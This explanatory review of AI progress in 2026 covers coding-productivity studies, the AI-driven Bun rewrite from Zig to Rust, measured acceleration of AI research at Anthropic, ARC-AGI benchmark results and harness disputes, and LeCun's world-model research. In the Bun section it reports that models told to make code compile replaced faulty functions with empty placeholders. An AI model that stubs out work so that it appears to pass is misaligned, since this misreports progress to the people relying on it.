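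The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain all of the increase, because other things at the company were changing too. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

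Even that figure depends on the method. Two alternative methods compared each developer only with people who had not yet started using AI. They gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. In their main analysis, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising over the following months. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive people may use it more.

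The developers don't seem to have reached the target by gaming it. Splitting up the work would have made the median pull request smaller, but it grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This may partly explain why METR's developers, who were working on mature projects, did not get faster in early 2025.

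Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7 over the same period, so the tool's cost per pull request rose roughly twelvefold.

### From written code to software that people use

At He and colleagues' company, the first bottleneck was review. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work and covered 84% of pull requests by the end. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

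The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues could not measure serious faults or how hard the code would be to maintain, and problems of either kind might take years to show up.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from 224 organisations, human review tended to fall as signs of automation increased. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

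In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain through to finished software, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. The increases below are for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

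| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase in coding activity that people often quote is the figure for commits, whereas releases rose by 30%. Writing the code is only one stage, and someone still has to fit the changes together, test them and decide whether the result is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (A value of zero would mean that extra code was useless without more human effort.)

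A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how severe this is. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human work, with both starting at 1 and counting equally:

Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles while human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. A better code-writing model may therefore add little until it can also review and test code. These figures are not forecasts, because the real process has several stages with different weights.

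Even released software may go unused. The researchers found that more new apps appeared from mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where more of the benefit might be.

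### Half a million lines in eleven days

The strongest case on the other side is the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased Anthropic model to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that within 11 days the model had translated all 535,496 lines and the new code passed the full set of tests on every platform. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers about a year.

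At peak, 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, shown only the changes, looked for mistakes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full translation took about two days, but none of it compiled, so it could not yet run. When Sumner told the models to fix this, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders, and he had to change the reviewing copies' instructions to stop them.

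Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the costs and the comparison with human engineers are self-reported. But users can test the new version themselves. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had been shipping it since June. Sumner counts 19 new bugs, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that the new version fixes.

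This project avoided most of the bottlenecks that slow ordinary software development. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automated checks could test whether it did. Bun also had many users. Few projects start with all of these advantages, but for those that do, engineering work that would have taken a year can now take less than two weeks.

### How much faster Anthropic has become

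Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This figure is self-reported and is a poor measure of speed. At He and colleagues' company, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. Total output would have risen tenfold if people had kept writing as much as before, but output per developer only about doubled. Most of the AI's code therefore replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

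Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its research. In September 2026 it found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated the speedup at the time to be at least 1.5 times.

An outside review soon produced a higher figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about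 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that number very uncertain.

The result depends on which models and tests the researchers include. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

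Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

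Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the company wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

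### Company profits

The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

People who expected coding assistants to bring a matching rise in finished software or profits were too early, but on bounded programming tasks, people have more often expected too little. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

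## ARC-AGI, a test built to expose the limits of language models

Language models do well at programming partly because they have learned from so much code. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published a test meant to remove that advantage, using puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. The test has had three versions, and AI systems did badly on each when it appeared. By November 2026 the best model had scored more than 95% on all three.

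### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games. He argued that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program that has played millions of games, for example, may beat every living player and still be unable to learn draughts.

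He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks a system can learn, how different they are from what it has met before, what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two people with the same background reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. By this definition, the first is more intelligent.

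*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's definition, questions whether something as broad as intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, though it accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical problem, that a test built from one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition could still raise this objection to ARC's coloured grids.

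### A grid puzzle

Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of grids in up to ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a simple task of this kind, made up for illustration:

- In the first pair, a small blue ring surrounds a single black cell. In the second grid, that cell has turned yellow.
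- In the next pair, a larger blue ring surrounds nine black cells, and beside it is a small ring with one cell missing from its side. Afterwards the nine cells are yellow, but the broken ring has not changed.
- The new grid contains a closed blue outline in the shape of an L.

The first pair fits many rules, such as "turn a black cell yellow if it has blue on all four sides". The next pair excludes that rule, because the cell in the middle of the large ring touches no blue. That pair also excludes filling every ring, broken or not. The simplest remaining rule is to fill any area completely enclosed by blue, so the solver should colour the inside of the L yellow.

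The puzzle requires no words or facts, only basic ideas, for example that a shape is an object and can have an inside. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other tasks should not help. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid, but its tasks combine several rules and take people about five minutes.

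The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 5%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up that year to run the contests. The best contest entry that year scored 55.5%. At the end of the year o3-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 88%.

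GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2's tasks in July 2026, about sixteen months after the test's release. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of these games, which it calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan a route. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

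To make winning by luck unlikely, the foundation had software press buttons at random for a million steps. It rejected any level the software beat, except for a game's first level. It also kept 110 of the games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is:

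(h / a)²

An AI that needs ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1% for the level. (It gets a small, capped bonus for needing fewer.) Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose an AI matches the person on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and four times as many on the third, then gets stuck:

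(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%

It has finished three of the five levels but scores only 11%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking doesn't add to the count.

ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore make the gap between AI and human performance look larger than it is. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI used the official records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The company had a reason to make people look less impressive, but the figure is plausible because anyone who gives up gets nothing for the remaining levels.

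### From half a percent to a perfect score

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then changed the human baseline from the second-best of ten players to a more typical player among those who finished the level. After rescoring, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch result, 0.50%.

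Chollet said soon after the launch that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise came within months:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (history) | Winning contest program | About 20% | – | – |
| 2024 (history) | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
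| Late 2024 (history) | o3-preview | 88% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% (standard harness), 99.9% (OpenAI's context management) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% (harness not stated) |

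GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto called the result both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and wrote that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Models did saturate it by then, so ARC-AGI-3, like METR's tasks for measuring time horizons, is now too easy to separate the best models.

The November 2026 version of ARC Prize's results table also lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. These scores are not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, because the table does not specify the harness and lists Astra at 99.95%.

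Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Solving static puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can explore a game.

### The harness dispute

A harness is the software that shows the model each frame of the game, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest parts of the game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

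OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept its reasoning and had it summarise old material rather than lose it. The model also produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

This 38.3% isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, though some coverage used the two scores to put OpenAI ahead. OpenAI used the public games, which are easier than the private ones behind Opus 5's score. The official comparison is also in question because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize may have connected to OpenAI's model through an older method that lacked features Anthropic's model already had.

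Chollet accepted much of the complaint. In a response that The Decoder quoted, he said that harnesses made for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. He considered general settings open to every customer acceptable if ARC Prize reported them along with the cost, but admitted that letting companies use different settings created "a potential parity issue".

His distinction matters because a harness made for particular games can produce very misleading results. Researchers at Duke University built such a harness after seeing three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game where it had scored zero without help. Much of the intelligence behind that score came from the researchers, and on another game the model scored zero with or without the harness.

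ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September. The standard one let the model carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the private games:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
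|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the second score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

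TNW's headline goes too far, though. Both harnesses used the same model, and the Provider Adapter supplied no strategy for the games. It let the model keep its earlier reasoning, as a person playing would. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what Astra can do with an ordinary memory. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The 62.7% is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with that harness too.

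### Where the gains came from

The gains on ARC-AGI began with models such as o1 and o3, whose developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason before answering. Pre-training alone does not explain them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the latest base models still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026.

At first, high scores depended heavily on computing. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, o3-preview cost about $200 a task to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and over $1,000 to reach 88%. About a year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents a task, roughly 400 times less. Developers had found ways to reach the same score with far less computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods, also found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand.

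On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low setting for reasoning per move to 62.7% at the maximum. The increase wasn't consistent, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off. With the Provider Adapter, the setting made little difference to the score. A model that retains its earlier reasoning has less need to repeat it. The adapter also cost less at every setting.

Some of the gains may also come from practice on similar puzzles, a source of skill that Chollet wanted to exclude. A company can have a model invent thousands of grid puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that companies did something like this for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not they were targeting the test. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct ARC colours, such as 3 to green, though the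 instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

The same suspicion arose over Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. ARC Prize credited the model's score of 30.16% to better reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional game before making a move, yet did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on that genre of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

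### Tuning or a new ingredient

Chollet answers that reasoning at the time of use was new. ARC Prize began in 2024 to test whether general AI would need new ideas. Between 2019 and 2024, developers vastly enlarged their models but made little progress on his puzzles. The foundation says this is because base models retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, whereas reasoning models can adapt, to some extent, to a task they have not seen.

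The contrary answer is that developers got there by training and using language models better. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to pre-training and reinforcement learning, both of which it was already using. Even in the foundation's own account, reasoning seems to have developed gradually. It began as an outside technique for getting GPT-3 to write out its steps, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

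Both answers fit the scores because they are about different things. People who expected bigger base models alone to solve ARC were wrong. So were people who took the early scores as proof that language models could not adapt to new problems, since raising the scores did not require abandoning those models. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have wider objections to language models that a puzzle test can't settle.

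ARC Prize was too pessimistic in expecting that even an AI able to solve the games would need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the standard runs, Astra invented its own shorthand for recording the state of a game and planning its moves.

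The cheapest run still cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### A world with an undo button

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a top score would not prove general AI. The games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a definite way to win.

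The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That would include folding a shirt, but nothing in ARC-AGI-3 resembles that task. The games advance only when the model acts, every position fits on a grid of coloured cells, and some games let the player undo a move. A robot has none of these advantages and must also cope with physical contact.

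Scores on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, suggest that ARC-AGI-3's games reveal little about this skill. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Anthropic figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On ARC-AGI-3, the same two models are only about two points apart in ARC Prize's table, with Astra ahead.

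## World models as an alternative to language models

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much they improve. He accepts that they are useful, and told Wired that they were getting really good at writing code, but that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He was still calling them a dead end at the RAISE summit in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

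LeCun wants to build world models instead of language models. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. *From language models to world models*, an explainer by France's data protection authority, CNIL, notes that he wants a model to represent possible future states of the world as well as its present one. In November 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models.

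### Whether text holds enough about the world

LeCun has made three main arguments in talks and interviews over the years. The best known is about data:

1. People and animals learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching it and acting in it.
2. Text records little of this knowledge, because writers leave out what every reader already knows.
3. A system that learns only from text will therefore lack knowledge that human-level intelligence requires.

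He supports it with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data from the eyes at about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a very large language model. Olmo 3's main training run used about a fifth as much, assuming roughly four bytes a token.

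Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. One second of looking at a wall is almost identical to the next, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. People blind from birth also learn to reason well. LeCun replies that repetition in video is useful, because a system can learn only from data that has regular structure.

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun used the argument to make a specific prediction. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. They had evidently learned a good deal of everyday physics from text, so the second premise is much weaker than he thought.

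The argument is stronger for physical skill, such as knowing how hard to turn a stiff tap. But leading models now learn from images as well as text, so an argument about models trained only on text no longer applies to them. Claude Fable 5.2's score on RoboDojo, the simulated robot test, suggests that such models know something useful about movement, though the model still fails often.

### Whether errors must compound

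LeCun's next argument is about how language models write:

1. A language model produces its answer one token at a time.
2. Each token has some chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot get back on course afterwards.
3. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is therefore (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer.

This is the same formula as for a task of a hundred steps, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens reasoning about a maths problem and gets the right answer 95% of the time. If LeCun's second premise were true, the model could make only about one error per million tokens. The model is much more likely to be making many errors and correcting them. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because an attempt that recovers from a mistake scores as well as one that never made it.

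METR's results also count against LeCun's argument. If random errors accumulated over time, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all tasks of the same length, but it consistently passed some and consistently failed others. Long tasks are still harder for language models, but the exponential decline he described is not inevitable.

### Whether planning needs a world model

The last argument is the one behind his research programme:

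1. To plan, an agent has to compare possible actions by their results before it takes any of them.
2. It therefore needs a model that predicts the results of actions.
3. Language models predict which words come next, not what an action will do.
4. They therefore cannot plan, except by imitating plans in their training data.

The third premise is the weak one. A model often has to predict the effects of an action to predict the next line of a story or a repair manual. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which would be very hard to do by copying plans.

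A programming agent can run its code and see what happens, so it doesn't have to predict everything in advance. A robot holding an egg has less freedom to experiment, because a mistake can break the egg. Words are also poorly suited to calculating how a half-full bag will sag when a gripper lifts it by one corner. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for robots than for programming or games.

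### How V-JEPA 2 works

LeCun's group at Meta tried the alternative on real robot arms in June 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a model that learns mostly by watching videos. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", a design that LeCun proposed in 2022. It works in four steps:

1. Hide parts of a video. The training software cuts each clip into small blocks, 16 pixels square and two frames long, and removes some of them.
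2. Predict the missing parts. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as a representation. A second network predicts the representation of the hidden blocks. The software compares this prediction with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.
3. Add robot actions. The team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on recordings of a robot arm. Given the current camera frame, the position of the arm and a movement, it predicts the representation of the next frame.
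4. Plan towards a goal image. The encoder processes a picture of the desired result. The software then tries out many possible movements in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

The measure of closeness in the last step is:

distance(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − g‖

Here a is a possible movement, s is the arm's position, and z and g are the representations of the current view and the goal image. P is the predictor, and the bars mean the sum of the differences between the two lists of numbers. In the team's timed tests, the software sampled 800 movements, drew new samples around the best ones and repeated this for ten rounds. The robot then made the chosen movement, took a new picture and planned again.

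A model that predicts representations doesn't have to predict every pixel. Nobody can predict exactly where each leaf on a tree will be in a second, and a robot's task rarely depends on it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this approach as learning which parts of the future are predictable and relevant. The encoder could give every video the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Comparing the predictions with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder helps prevent this.

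The team used more than a million hours of internet video and a million images for the first stage, but less than 62 hours of robot video for the second. The robot video came from Droid, a public dataset in which people operate a robot arm remotely. The team trained the model without information about which task each recording showed or whether the attempt succeeded.

### What the robot arms could do

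Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations. Octo had already been trained on more than a million robot recordings, and the team fine-tuned it on all of Droid. In the second laboratory, they also tested Cosmos, a video-generation model, using the same planning method.

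| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

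Each laboratory ran only ten trials of each task, so the 65% for grasping a cup means 13 successes in 20, which is consistent with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo on the cup tasks is still too large to be luck. The comparison with Cosmos is less informative, because Cosmos was not designed to control robots and the team believed no one had tried using it that way before.

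V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with four minutes for Cosmos. Picking up and placing an object took 18 movements, or nearly five minutes of planning. By contrast, the π0 robot model is designed to issue 50 commands a second.

People also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The software switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of movements. The grasping tasks used only one picture, which may be why the arm succeeded less often at grasping the box than at picking it up and placing it. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

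Planning a long task without these pictures is much harder. If an arm had only ten possible movements at each step, there would be 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 18 movements. The model's predictions also get worse the further ahead they go, because each builds on the one before. LeCun's complaint about errors compounding in language models therefore also applies to his own world model. The robot can correct some errors by observing the scene again after each movement, much as a language model can correct some by rereading its output.

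The video training gave more impressive results on a test of predicting what people in a kitchen would do one second later. The score is roughly the percentage of cases in which the right action is among the model's top five guesses. The smallest V-JEPA 2 model, with 300 million weights, scored 32.7, and the largest scored 39.7. The best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion weights, scored 27.6. This supports LeCun's view that video teaches some things more efficiently than text, though the test covers only kitchens and V-JEPA 2 gets less accurate when predicting further ahead.

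### AMI Labs and the newest results

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding to build*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said that the company is starting with fundamental research, so unlike some startups it can't release a product in three months and have revenue in six. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money.

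Much of the recent work from LeCun and his collaborators aims to make these models smaller and easier to train. LeWorldModel has only about 15 million weights and learns directly from pixels. French Tech Journal reports that the model plans 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks. If that gain carried over to the same tasks, it would cut V-JEPA 2's planning time from 16 seconds to a third of a second. That would still be slow for catching a falling cup, but fast enough for much careful handling of objects.

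Other results have been mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) covers papers that LeCun's circle released in late May, which gave theoretical support for the JEPA method but showed that current models were brittle. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports that Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a conference in July that JEPA has a built-in advantage over world models that generate images. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but V-JEPA 2 plans faster than Cosmos, which is consistent with her claim.

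On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study claiming that a small model with the right training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Three days later, an AI influencer announced that LeCun had been right (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*). Even if the claim is correct, a robot needs more than a good picture of the world. V-JEPA 2, for example, recognised motion very well but failed to grasp a box three times out of four.

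The companies that make language models have been putting them into robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A production line is much more predictable than an unfamiliar laboratory, so this figure can't be compared directly with V-JEPA 2's. Still, such useful factory work makes it hard to call the approach a dead end for robotics.

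### Sutton, Marcus and Karpathy

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in a 2025 interview. He argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. A child who touches a hot pan finds out immediately that it was a mistake, but a model that imitates text has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens can show that its output was wrong. Sutton wants agents that keep learning from their own actions for as long as they operate.

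Developers have partly answered him by using reinforcement learning, since a model that is scored on its attempts at a maths problem is learning from experience. But they normally stop adjusting the weights before release, so the model doesn't get better at a job by doing it for six months. It can keep notes, which helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, but notes are a poor substitute for practice in some kinds of work, just as a book is a poor substitute for practice in learning to juggle.

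Sutton's objection also applies to the first stage of V-JEPA 2, in which the model only watches video. In the embodied AI chapter of its March 2025 report on the future of AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video. V-JEPA 2 did need recordings of actions before it could control a robot arm, but 62 hours of someone else's actions were enough for simple tasks.

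Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are unreliable on anything too different from their training data. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, which uses explicit facts and rules, as a calculator or a database does. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. His timing was poor, since GPT-4 came out a year later, but some of his advice has held up. Language models now get many of their best results by writing programs and checking proofs with other software, which are both symbolic methods.

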